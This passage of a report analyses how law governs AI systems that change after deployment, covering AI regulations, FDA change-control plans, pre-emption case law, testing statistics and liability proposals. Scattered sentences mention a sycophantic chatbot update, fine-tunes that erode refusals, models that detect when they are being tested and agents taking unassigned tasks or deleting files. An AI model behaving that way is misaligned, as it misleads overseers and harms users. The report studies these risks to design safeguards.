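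New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Like that law, it requires a report on substantially modified models but doesn't define "substantially modified". It is stricter in other respects. For example, developers generally have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws are mainly about disclosure, so a developer that substantially modifies a model must publish a report but doesn't need approval under either law.

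### Cars and aircraft

Vehicle regulators have longer experience with products that change through software updates. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, applies in the EU, Japan and many other places, but not in the United States. Under the regulation, an authority examines the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then decides whether each update affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes or steering. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before release. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and sends the update.

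The process must include several precautions that Knight Capital and CrowdStrike lacked when their updates failed. The manufacturer must identify which vehicles will receive the update and confirm that it is compatible with their software and hardware. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state. Each approved set of software can carry an identification number, so an inspector can check what a car is running.

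This approach suits frequent updates because the authority doesn't have to examine each one. But the manufacturer classifies its own changes, and it can follow an orderly process and still release a bad model. The approach is also designed for updates that someone sends. If a car changed its own driving model on the road, the manufacturer would have no opportunity to decide whether the change mattered.

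European aviation guidance has avoided that problem by leaving such systems out. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) machine learning guidance, published in March 2024, covers models that developers train before operation and then freeze, and offers no way to approve a model that learns in flight. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications, again built around models that the applicant trains and tests before use. An airline can collect data from its flights and have the manufacturer train a better version, but that version must go through the approval process for design changes.

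The AI Act applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Commission must take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes the rules for those industries. Those requirements include the article on feedback loops but not the exception for planned learning, which is in a different part of the act. If EASA later wants to accept aircraft systems that keep learning, it will need its own rule.

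### Three difficult changes

Three hypothetical changes show what each European threshold detects. In the first, a company fine-tunes a model on 6,000 examples, and the model starts giving harmful answers on many unrelated subjects, as happened in the fine-tuning experiments. In the second, a company retrains a model on newer text, using 40 per cent of the original computing power, and its test results barely change. In the third, a developer releases an update every month for a year. Each update lowers the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by one percentage point, so the rate falls from 98 per cent to 86 per cent over the year.

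| Change | Rule for high-risk systems | One-third threshold for another company's changes | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune, wide effect | New assessment, if the effect was unplanned and affects compliance | Not reached | New report, if the signatory notices the effect |
| Large retraining, little effect | Probably no new assessment | Reached | Probably no new report outside the regular schedule |
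| Twelve small losses | Unclear, because each update may look harmless | Almost certainly not reached | The six-monthly update should reveal the loss |

The one-third threshold gives the wrong answer for both the first and the second change. The Commission can correct this, because the threshold is only an indication of whether a modification is significant. But a company that fine-tunes a model will naturally read it as permission not to investigate further. In California and New York, the result for all three changes depends on what the developer wrote in its framework.

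Compute thresholds can also be arbitrary when changes accumulate. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then updates it repeatedly, using 10²⁴ operations each time. The sixth update brings the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶, which makes the model a frontier model under California law, even though that update may be no more dangerous than the fifth.

For high-risk systems, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges the extra cost. The suggestion is sound, and the definition of that term supports it because the reference point is the *initial* assessment. The FDA asks for a similar comparison with the original version in a PCCP.

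### Compute, purpose or behaviour

Compute is a practical trigger because a company knows how much it used before it has tested anything, and a regulator can check the figure against records. A high threshold also exempts thousands of small companies that adapt models for harmless uses. Compute is reasonable for deciding which of two companies should document a model, because it indicates roughly how much of the training each one did. But it is a poor measure of danger, because removing a safeguard takes very little compute, even though building a new capability usually takes a lot.

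Checking a system's intended purpose reveals changes that no technical measure would detect. In another of CERRE's examples, a company connects a general-purpose chat system to a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The model's weights do not change, but the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This check is harder to apply when staff use a general assistant to compare a few candidates informally, or when an AI agent takes on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. It also misses cases where a system keeps its purpose but performs worse, as the insulin app would after a bad update.

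Measured behaviour is the best of the three triggers for safety, because it is closest to what injures people. It has the same circularity as OpenAI's rule on unexpected increases in capability, but a company can avoid this by running a fixed set of inexpensive tests on every version and a full assessment only when the results differ too much from those of the version originally assessed. SecureBio took four days to discover the lost refusals in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that a targeted test needn't delay a release for long.

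Tests also raise false alarms. If a company takes 50 independent measurements, each with a 5 per cent chance of crossing its limit by luck, about 92 per cent of harmless updates will set off at least one alarm. The company can widen the limits or repeat failed tests, but it should set those rules in advance, like the acceptance criteria in a PCCP. Fixed tests also miss problems nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI found with sycophancy, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A change of purpose should therefore remain a separate trigger, and a very large retraining should prompt a full assessment even if the quick tests raise no alarm.

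Even good measurements of one system can miss a danger that arises in another. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its system, as its approved plan allows, and the risk scores become more accurate for elderly patients. Nobody has altered the ward system, but it now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, and it may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, and the act doesn't make clear who should have tested the two systems together.

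## Whether regulatory approval protects against a lawsuit

If a vendor recalibrates its system within an approved plan and a patient later sues, how much the approval protects the vendor in the United States depends mainly on how thoroughly the regulator examined the product. For most AI devices, approval helps the maker's defence but does not block the suit.

### Breaking a rule and obeying one

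In most states, a defendant who breaks a safety law without a good excuse is automatically negligent, provided the law aims to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the plaintiff. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Some states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision while driving his buggy at night without the lights a statute required. New York's highest court held that the omission was negligence in itself, so jurors were not free to overlook it, but that it counted only if it had contributed to the collision.

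Obeying a rule is evidence of care, but jurors may still find that a reasonable company would have done more, because regulators often set minimum standards and a rule may be older than the danger. Similarly, under the 1998 Restatement, a product that complies with a safety regulation may still be defective, while one that breaks it is defective as to the risks the regulation addresses. A few states give compliance more weight. Texas, for example, presumes that a maker isn't liable for a risk if the federal government approved the product after fully considering its risks and benefits, though the plaintiff can rebut that presumption.

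These rules concern binding requirements, which include an authorised PCCP but not FDA guidance. A plaintiff could still cite the guidance as evidence of good practice. (In the EU, breaking certain mandatory safety rules creates a presumption of defect.)

### Pre-emption for medical devices

Pre-emption is the rule that US federal law can displace a conflicting state-law claim. Where it applies, jurors never consider whether the maker was careful. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose a safety requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one. State tort duties can count as requirements, so pre-emption depends largely on what the FDA required of the particular device.

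In the Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), a patient needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through the 510(k) route, which then took an average of 20 hours per device, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval. The FDA checked whether the lead was equivalent to older ones, not whether any of them was safe. The agency warned Medtronic that presenting the clearance as official approval would be misleading. The Court held that the agency hadn't required any particular design, so the patient could sue over the design. Her claims about manufacturing and warnings also survived, because the federal rules on those subjects applied to almost all devices alike.

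In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, although the label set a limit of eight and advised against using the catheter in arteries like his. The device had full premarket approval, which meant that the FDA had weighed its benefits against its risks and that Medtronic couldn't make changes affecting safety without permission. The Court held that such approval imposes requirements on a device, so federal law barred claims that Medtronic should have designed, tested or labelled the approved catheter differently.

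A patient can still sue the maker of a fully approved device for breaking a federal requirement. Lawyers call this a parallel claim because the state duty matches the federal one, so damages only give the maker another reason to comply. But the exception is narrow. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court barred claims that a company had deceived the FDA, reasoning that policing such fraud is the agency's job. The patient therefore needs an ordinary state-law claim, such as careless manufacture, based on conduct that also broke a federal rule.

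Courts disagree about how specific that federal rule must be. In *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010), a federal appeals court let a patient with a faulty hip implant rely on general rules about quality control. The Supreme Court's decision in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) has given device makers a new argument against such claims. A Missouri jury had awarded more than $1 million to a man who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer and said its label should have warned him. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without a cancer warning, and the pesticide statute has a pre-emption clause "nearly identical" to the one for devices. The Court held, seven to two, that federal law barred the claim. State and federal law both required adequate warnings, but the Court found that comparison too general to save the claim.

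Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), written from the defence side, argues that quality-control rules like those in *Bausch* are now too general as well. Mass Torts Made Perfect's *Why Durnell Doesn't Totally Rock the Boat for Plaintiffs* (2026), an announcement for a plaintiffs' webinar, argues that the ruling should affect only pesticides. That is hard to reconcile with the opinion, which names the device statute among the laws with similar clauses. But Reed Smith reads too much into the opinion, because Monsanto had used the label the agency approved, whereas the patient in *Bausch* accused the manufacturer of breaking federal rules.

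### The route most AI devices take

Nearly all AI devices come through the 510(k) route, so *Lohr* is usually the relevant case, and clearance doesn't prevent a patient from suing over the design. 510(k) clearance is also far more common than full approval among medical devices generally. The Supreme Court noted in *Riegel* that in 2005 the FDA authorised 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave full approval to 32.

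The insulin app would probably take the 510(k) route too, because the FDA classes software that recommends changes to insulin treatment as a moderate-risk device. The agency sets "special controls" for that type of device, and a control that is specific enough can override a state-law duty on the same point. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a detailed FDA rule on tampon warnings had this effect. The app's maker might therefore defeat a claim about one line of its label, but not the whole suit.

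Bloomberg Law reports that makers of AI devices outside the highest-risk group could apply for any of the three FDA routes, depending on the device's use and risk. Protection from lawsuits is one reason to choose full approval, the most demanding route, though few makers seem to consider that reason enough.

As of early December 2026, there is no known ruling on a device with an authorised PCCP. Such plans are still new and uncommon, so the answers in the table are predictions based on older cases.

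| What the maker does | Device cleared through 510(k) | Device with full premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Departs from its protocol | The patient can sue, and the departure helps her | A parallel claim probably survives |
| Follows its protocol, and harm results | The patient can sue, but compliance helps the maker | Federal law probably bars the claim |
| Withholds an update the plan allowed | The patient can sue, and the maker has one less excuse | Federal law probably bars the claim, unless the plan required the update |

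### When the maker departs from its plan

Suppose the insulin app's plan forbids releasing any monthly version that increases harmful doses for young children. Tests show an increase, the maker releases the version anyway, and a six-year-old has a seizure after an overdose. If the FDA cleared the app through 510(k), the parents can sue and cite the breach of the plan. States differ on whether the breach is automatically negligence, partly because Congress left enforcement of the device statute to the government. Even where it isn't, few jurors would excuse a company that ignored its own failed test.

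If the device had full approval, the parents would have an unusually good parallel claim. The protocol applies to one device and specifies the test, so the maker can't dismiss it as too general. A state duty not to release a version that failed this test adds nothing to the federal duty.

They would still have to prove that the departure caused the seizure. If the maker had only failed to file the record of a test that the version passed, its breach would be irrelevant. The parents may also not know what the plan required, since much of it is likely to be confidential. The court in *Bausch* took that problem into account and let the patient seek the manufacturer's documents before describing the breach in detail. Other courts have dismissed complaints that didn't identify a specific breach at the start.

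### When the maker follows its plan

Suppose the new version passes every test but gives harmful doses to pregnant patients, whom the plan didn't list as a separate group. If the FDA cleared the app through 510(k), the maker can tell jurors that FDA reviewers examined its tests and accepted them. Jurors could still reasonably agree with a patient who answers that the maker proposed the groups, that every diabetes specialist knows pregnancy changes the need for insulin, and that one more comparison would have cost little.

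The maker might argue that the plan itself brings the protection *Lohr* denied, because the FDA examined how this particular device would stay safe and bound the maker to the agreed tests. This argument is untested and is better than the one Medtronic had in 1996, but a judge would probably reject it. A 510(k) device changed under a plan must still be substantially equivalent to its predicate, and the plan mainly excuses the maker from filing another application. The Court in *Lohr* treated 510(k) clearance similarly, as an exemption from full review.

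If the app had full approval, a state duty to test pregnant patients separately would add to the federal plan, so *Riegel* would probably bar the claim. The patient's best reply is that *Riegel* protected a catheter in the form the FDA had approved, but the FDA never saw this version of the app. The maker would answer that the approval included the plan and that Congress allows the maker to release any version that follows it.

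The maker has the better reading of the statute, but its position goes further than the reasoning of *Riegel*. In that case, the FDA had weighed the benefits and risks of the catheter itself. For an updated model, the FDA has reviewed only the original version and a method for testing later ones. The difference is greater when the app adapts to each patient, because the FDA can't examine every estimate the app will produce.

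### When the maker withholds an update

In the third case, the maker discovers that the app overdoses people who have recently been ill. The maker's plan allows it to release a fix after a week of testing, but it holds the fix for three months to include it in a larger release. A patient suffers an overdose in the meantime.

For a 510(k) device, the ordinary law on post-sale duties applies. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) helps the patient because a maker that has one can't argue that it was waiting for a new clearance. A maker without a PCCP might be able to argue this, and it hasn't broken any rule, because PCCPs are optional. RAPS's *Experts*, a report on a conference session, reports that an FDA official confirmed this. Obtaining a PCCP can therefore slightly worsen a maker's position in this kind of suit, although it also lets the maker prevent the injury.

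Two drug cases offer a comparison for a device with full approval. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against that method. According to Wolfman and Feldman's *PLIVA v. Mensing and Its Implications*, the Court held that FDA approval of a brand-name drug's label generally doesn't pre-empt a claim for failure to warn. A brand-name maker could strengthen its label first and seek the agency's approval afterwards, so it could obey both state and federal law.

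In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), by contrast, the Supreme Court barred claims by patients who had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic versions of a stomach drug. Federal law required generic labels to match the brand-name label, so the generic makers couldn't add a warning on their own. They could have asked the FDA for help, but the Court considered only what they could do independently.

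By this test, the insulin app's maker resembles the brand-name company. Because its plan let it send the repair without asking permission, it could have obeyed both laws, so the patient's claim should survive.

But drug and device pre-emption rest on different grounds. Congress wrote no general pre-emption clause for prescription drugs like these, so the Court had to ask whether obeying both laws was impossible. The device clause bars *additional* state requirements even if the maker could easily meet them. A plan that permits an update doesn't require it, so a state duty to send the update looks like an additional requirement. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in a brain implant case, *McMullen v. Medtronic* (2005). An FDA regulation allowed Medtronic to add a warning before the agency approved the wording but didn't require the company to do so, so the court held that state law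 couldn't require it either.

*Durnell* supports the same conclusion. The law firm Dechert notes that the two dissenting justices thought Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without prior approval. The majority disagreed, and added in a footnote that being able to do so would have made no difference, because the agency hadn't required the warning. Although the footnote gave a secondary reason in a case about pesticide labels, it makes the comparison with *Wyeth* much less useful to a patient whose device has full approval.

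Her best hope lies in the wording of the plan. If the protocol states that the maker *will* retrain the model when harmful doses exceed a certain rate, a maker that fails to do so violates a federal requirement, and she has a parallel claim. She might also argue that the maker failed to report injuries to the FDA as the law requires. A federal appeals court accepted such a claim in *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), though Reed Smith considers the decision wrong, especially after *Durnell*. She would need to show that a report would have led to a warning or repair in time.

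### Whether approval should protect makers

In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped, so experts at the FDA are better placed to weigh the harm against the benefit. He also inferred from the statute that Congress had worried about patients who would go without new devices if juries in fifty states could each set their own standard. This reasoning partly applies to AI updates. If the insulin app's maker lost one lawsuit because doses were too large and another because they were too small, it might have to choose between conflicting standards or maintain separate versions. Protection from lawsuits could also reward planning, since a maker that submits to the FDA's full review and writes precise tests would know in advance what the law requires.

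Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, replied that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients after a series of device disasters and had shown no sign that it wanted to end their lawsuits. The law gave people injured by approved devices no federal compensation to replace those lawsuits. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even thorough regulation can't anticipate every danger that appears over years of use.

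Tschider, a legal scholar, similarly argues that if the FDA can't reasonably reduce the risk of injury from AI devices, injured patients should be able to turn to product liability. Her concern is justified for devices with full approval, but most AI devices were cleared through 510(k), where the pre-emption clause is a much smaller obstacle to lawsuits.

An approval can become outdated, which is a particular problem for a system that changes. Suppose the FDA fully approves the insulin app and its plan in 2027, and by 2029 a new test costing $50,000 a year could prevent 100 overdoses a year. At the earlier hypothetical average of $50,000 per harm, the test would save $5 million a year. A jury could easily find a maker negligent for leaving it out. With pre-emption, the maker would owe the patients nothing, even though the plan wouldn't stop it from running extra tests.

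The majority in *Durnell* answered a similar objection by listing the ways pesticide regulation can respond to new evidence. Manufacturers must report harmful effects, the agency can demand data or a new label, and anyone can petition it. The FDA has comparable powers over approved devices, but these help only if the evidence reaches the agency promptly. The recall studies found that many recalled AI devices had no matching report, which is a reason to doubt that it will.

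Pre-emption also affects how makers write their plans. If a plan commits the maker to retraining at a stated error rate and the maker does nothing, an injured patient has a parallel claim. The patient probably has no such claim if the plan only allows retraining. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer a plan that says the maker "may" retrain to one that says it "will". The FDA can counter this by refusing to authorise a plan for a high-risk device unless the plan states when the maker has to act.

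## What a diligence standard for AI updated during deployment could contain

A commitment to retrain once errors reach a stated rate would make sense for many AI systems besides medical devices. Any developer can decide before launch how its system may change, how it will test each change and what will prompt it to intervene. The table incorporates those decisions into a possible seven-part standard of diligence. No court has adopted this standard, which combines rules that courts and regulators made for different products. No single source requires all seven parts.

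| Part of the standard | Main legal support | How binding the support is |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limits on permitted change | The US statute on PCCPs; the AI Act's exception for planned learning | A device maker must follow an authorised plan but needn't have one; the AI Act's exception covers only high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Tests of the update process as well as the first version | *Carroll Towing* and *The T. J. Hooper*; UN Regulation 156 on vehicle updates | State courts may follow the two cases but don't have to; the regulation binds car makers, though not in the United States |
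| Acceptance criteria fixed in advance | FDA guidance on PCCPs | Not binding until the FDA authorises a plan containing the criteria |
| Staged release | Industry practice, such as CrowdStrike's since 2024 | Evidence of custom only |
| Monitoring with set triggers | Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement; the German duty to monitor; Article 72 of the AI Act | Section 10 binds only where a state has adopted it; German courts enforce their duty; Article 72 covers only high-risk systems |
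| A tested means of rollback | UN Regulation 156; the SEC's order against Knight Capital | The regulation binds car makers; the order binds only Knight |
| Records | The EU's product liability directive; FDA guidance on PCCPs | The directive creates no general duty to keep records, but a court can presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence |

A developer can test whether its update process would stop a bad version by feeding it versions with deliberate faults. If the process stops 14 of 20, it catches an estimated 70 per cent of such faults, although with so few trials the true figure could be between about 46 and 88 per cent. OpenAI's process in April 2025 would probably have failed such a test for sycophancy.

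Staged release has the weakest legal support. A plaintiff could cite CrowdStrike's new practice as evidence of what careful companies do. Rule 407 wouldn't normally prevent this in a suit against another company, because courts generally don't apply it to improvements made by someone who isn't being sued.

An injured person wouldn't win just by showing that the developer left out one of the seven parts, because the jury would still decide whether reasonable care required it. That should depend on how dangerous the change is. A change to how an app calculates doses needs all seven parts, while a cosmetic change needs very little.

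### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests of a system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this approximation, 3 divided by the number of tests, the rule of three.

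If the tests alone can rule out only failure rates above 0.1 per cent, a system used a million times a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day, though the true number could be zero. Releasing the system first to 1 per cent of use would lower that limit to 10 failures a day. To reach the same limit for a full release, the developer would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If young children account for 2 per cent of the insulin app's uses, about 60 of 3,000 representative tests will involve them. If none of those 60 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for children is about 5 per cent, 50 times the bound for patients as a whole. The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 tests come from only 30 patients, and a fault affects every dose for the patients it touches, the developer has in effect run 30 tests and can't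 rule out a fault that affects nearly one patient in ten. Running more tests or including more varied patients doesn't help much with a language model that can detect when it is being tested.

The bound no longer applies when the model changes, because the new version has its own failure rate. The fine-tuning experiments showed that even a narrow change in training can raise that rate. The developer could run another 3,000 tests on each version, which is easy for an app with monthly updates if a computer can mark the results. Cursor's pace of nearly five versions a day would require more than 14,000 tests a day, which is practical for code but not for answers that a doctor has to read.

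Comparing versions can save some of this work. Suppose the developer runs both versions on 3,000 fresh cases and they give the same answer every time. By the same rule, the new version probably answers differently in at most 0.1 per cent of uses, so its failure rate probably exceeds the old version's by no more than that. Adding this to the old version's bound of 0.1 per cent gives the new version a bound of 0.2 per cent. Each of the two added bounds has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the total holds with at least 90 per cent confidence. The shortcut works well for a small repair but badly for a retrained chatbot, which words almost every answer differently.

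For continuous learning, the developer can test the learning rule on many simulated histories, but the bound then applies only to histories like those.

Staged release adds evidence from real use, but only if the developer notices the failures. If an update handles 1 per cent of a million daily uses and fails 0.1 per cent of the time, it will fail about 10 times a day. If users report one failure in ten, the developer can expect about one report a day, with about a 37 per cent chance of receiving none on the first day. The chance of receiving none over three days is about 5 per cent. The length of each stage should therefore depend on how often people notice and report the harm.

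### The standard applied to the insulin app

The app's monthly versions and its adaptation to each patient need different precautions. The figures in the table are invented.

| Part of the standard | Monthly update | Adaptation to one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on change | Retraining can change the model but can't add functions | The software keeps the estimate within 20 per cent of the doctor's figure |
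| Tests | Stored glucose records, with extra tests for small groups | Simulated patients who fall ill and recover |
| Acceptance criteria | No increase in harmful doses for any listed group | No advised dose takes a simulated patient below 70 |
| Staged release | 1 per cent of patients, then 10 per cent, then everyone | A daily limit on how far the estimate can fall |
| Monitoring trigger | Readings below 70 become more common in any group | Two readings below 70 after advised doses within a week |
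| Rollback | Engineers restore the previous version for all patients | The app returns to the doctor's figure and stops adapting |
| Records | Test results and the reasons for release | The estimate behind each dose and the readings that followed |

For the monthly update, the choice of tests matters more than their number. In the earlier example, a bad update added 2 harmful doses per 100,000 uses. A random set of 3,000 tests has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Suppose all the extra harm falls on young children, who account for 2 per cent of uses. The rate among them is then 1 in 1,000, so 3,000 tests on children's records have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault. The maker knows that children respond to insulin differently, so a jury could fairly expect it to run those tests.

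A small first stage wouldn't reveal this fault. Patients use the app 2 million times between updates, so even if 1 per cent of them kept the new version for that whole period, they would use it 20,000 times. The maker would expect 0.4 extra harmful doses, too few to notice. The trigger in the table is therefore a reading below 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. Such readings are much more common than seizures, so a rise in them shows up sooner.

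The maker can't release each patient's adaptation in stages, because each adaptation affects only one patient. The closest substitute is a daily limit on how much the estimate can change. If the estimate can fall by at most 2 points a day, it takes five days to go from 50 to 40, and the app collects readings after each dose during that time. The limit should apply only when the estimate falls, because a lower estimate means a larger dose. If it also slowed the rise back to 50 after the patient recovered from flu, her doses would be too large for up to five more days.

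The drawback is that a patient whose need for insulin rises sharply will get too little for a few days. The app should warn her of this and suggest that she call her doctor, so that she can act on the warning.

The two kinds of change affect each other. If something goes wrong in May and engineers restore April's version, it will start from an estimate on the patient's phone that May's version calculated, perhaps on a different scale. The maker therefore has to test its rollback with estimates that the newer version has already changed, as well as on a fresh copy of the app. If a monthly update alters the learning rule, the maker also has to repeat the tests on simulated illnesses, because the earlier results applied to the old rule.

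### Whether rules for medical devices suit other AI

Much of this standard comes from medical device regulation, because device makers, like AI developers, know far more about their products than the people who depend on them, and because the FDA has already worked out how to judge a change before anyone makes it. Sharkey goes further and argues for regulating AI as the United States regulates drugs and devices, with strict review before sale and lawsuits afterwards. A drug reaches a larger and more varied population after approval than it did in trials, so new dangers almost always emerge. Lawsuits help uncover them, and the regulator can then add requirements. She also sees liability as useful while regulators still know too little about AI to write good rules.

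Her argument is stronger for AI that changes than for drugs, because the dangers of each new version have to be discovered afresh. But by the time a court decides a case about one version, the developer may have released many more. The lawsuit can still reveal a weakness in the update process, which usually outlasts any single version.

The most serious objection to borrowing from devices is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use against which to judge a change. Kierans and colleagues point out that the underlying capabilities of such models can make them dangerous, whatever their makers intend. A representative test is also hard to define. If a chatbot had 1,000 distinct kinds of use and the developer wanted the 0.1 per cent bound for each, every version would need 3 million tests.

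Developers can partly meet this objection by setting limits on behaviour instead of use. A chatbot's plan could commit the developer to withholding any version that refuses fewer dangerous requests or handles long conversations about suicide less well. The list will always be incomplete, but a negligence court asks only about foreseeable harm, and many of the worst uses are well known. A business that builds a narrower product on the model, like the insulin app's maker, can be held to the full standard because that product has an intended use.

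Many harms from general-purpose AI are also harder to measure than an overdose. No sensor detects that a chatbot has encouraged someone to leave a marriage for bad reasons. A poor substitute measure can do damage, as OpenAI found when it rewarded users' approval. For harms like these, preset triggers have limited value, and the developer has to rely more on people reading samples of conversations, which means some loss of privacy. The standard is weaker for these harms, and inventing a precise threshold for something nobody can measure would only hide that weakness.

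Another objection is that staged release uses the first patients or users to protect everyone else. Each early user faces the same risk per use as in a full release, but people who wait get a version the developer has had time to correct. The developer could ask for volunteers or change who goes first each month. It could also leave vulnerable people out of the first stage, but then it would learn nothing about them from that stage. For the insulin app, a separate small stage for young children, with their parents' consent and daily checks by a nurse, would be better than sending them an update that only adults had tried.

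Compensation would make the arrangement fairer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines vaccine injury compensation, strict liability and pooled funds as possible models for AI. The vaccine analogy suits early users well, since they also take a risk that benefits others. But Tran questions whether public money should cover private technological risks where the public gains less than it does from vaccination. A developer that saves money by trying its updates on customers should itself pay into a compensation fund.

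There is also little evidence that planning changes in advance makes devices safer. No published study appears to have compared injuries from devices with and without a PCCP. The reasons for borrowing the method are therefore its logic and the failures it would probably have caught.

### Strict liability instead of a standard of care

Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. This would avoid most of these arguments about what care requires, because a developer would be liable for harm from the model's dangerous behaviour even if the developer had been careful. This kind of strict liability doesn't depend on a defect, so it wouldn't matter whether the behaviour was present at launch or came with the 20th update. A court also wouldn't have to decide whether to judge the cost of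 tests for one update or for the whole update process.

Weil also wants punitive damages to cover catastrophes that no company could pay for. Suppose a type of system causes 100 ordinary accidents for every 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster (invented figures). The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion, so the court in each ordinary case would add $10 million in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the disaster in advance and have a reason to prevent it. But the probability of disaster is as unknowable here as it is in the Learned Hand formula.

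American courts would need persuading to classify AI as abnormally dangerous. Under the Restatement, an activity in common usage isn't abnormally dangerous, and more than a billion people use AI. Weil could answer that only a few companies train frontier models. But the Restatement's comments treat electricity lines as common even where a single company runs them, so the argument may fail without a statute.

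Tran supports a move towards strict liability for a related reason: systems that adapt can behave in ways that no check before release would reveal. This is a good argument for compensating people after an accident but a weaker one against testing, since ordinary tests could easily have caught the failures at CrowdStrike and OpenAI. Insurance could connect strict liability to testing. Tran notes that major insurers are piloting cover for losses from chatbot errors. An insurer that prices a policy for a model in January is covering a different model by June, so it would have good reason to demand limits on change, test results for each version and a way to undo updates. Strict liability might therefore lead to much the same standard, enforced by insurers rather than juries.

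### Safe harbours for certified developers

A safe harbour protects developers that meet stated conditions. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices, and that a cap on liability, as in nuclear power, could encourage companies to apply. They also want certified companies to document how they weigh risks and to involve people with different expertise, because certifying companies for paperwork alone would repeat the mistakes the nuclear industry made before Fukushima.

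California's SB 813, a bill from 2025, would have helped a developer defend an injury suit if its model held a certificate from a state-designated private body at the time of the injury. That timing is sensible for a product that changes, if the certificate covers the version the injured person used. Otherwise, a certificate for January's version could still protect the developer in June, when it no longer sold that version.

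The RISE Act of 2025, a federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from certain suits over AI that professionals such as doctors use with clients, if the developers publish documents about the model's design and limits. Developers would have 30 days to revise those documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new type of failure. A model that changes every five hours would go through about 144 versions in that time. Even with monthly updates, a doctor might never see an accurate description of the version in use.

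A better safe harbour would use the seven parts as its conditions. The developer could receive a presumption of reasonable care for each version that passed tests fixed in advance, and lose it for any change outside the stated limits. An injured person should be able to rebut the presumption by naming an inexpensive test the developer left out. Otherwise, the safe harbour would have the same flaw as an outdated FDA approval.

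### Licensing and the bills in Congress

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as of 4 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, with private verification organisations carrying out the evaluations. Its effect on updates would depend largely on whether an update counts as a release. If every version needed approval, a company would have to wait before sending an urgent safety repair. But an update like the sycophantic one of April 2025 could reach hundreds of millions of people without review if only new models needed approval. Approving a plan for changes in advance would avoid both problems, as it does for medical devices.

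The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. This could suit frequent updates, because evaluators already on site wouldn't have to wait for an application. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let the government require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Of the three proposals, this comes closest to a stated limit on change. But like the companies' own policies, it concerns growing capabilities, so it might not cover an update that makes a model stop refusing requests it used to refuse.

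The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help a stranger whose files an AI agent deleted, but probably not the insulin app's patient, who is a user, not a third party. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Republican co-author Celeste Maloy said developers should show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use". The phrase "wide use" is helpful because it allows for a small first release.

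The third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has changed since the summer. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new feature, a new option for fine-tuning and the release of a model's weights. Retraining that weakens a model's refusals but leaves its features unchanged isn't obviously a change in how the developer *deploys* it. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to write more exact criteria, which could cover such retraining. It would also require a yearly independent audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. That audit could examine the update process as a whole, which a review of one model can't do. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version,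 from Representative Lori Trahan, as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

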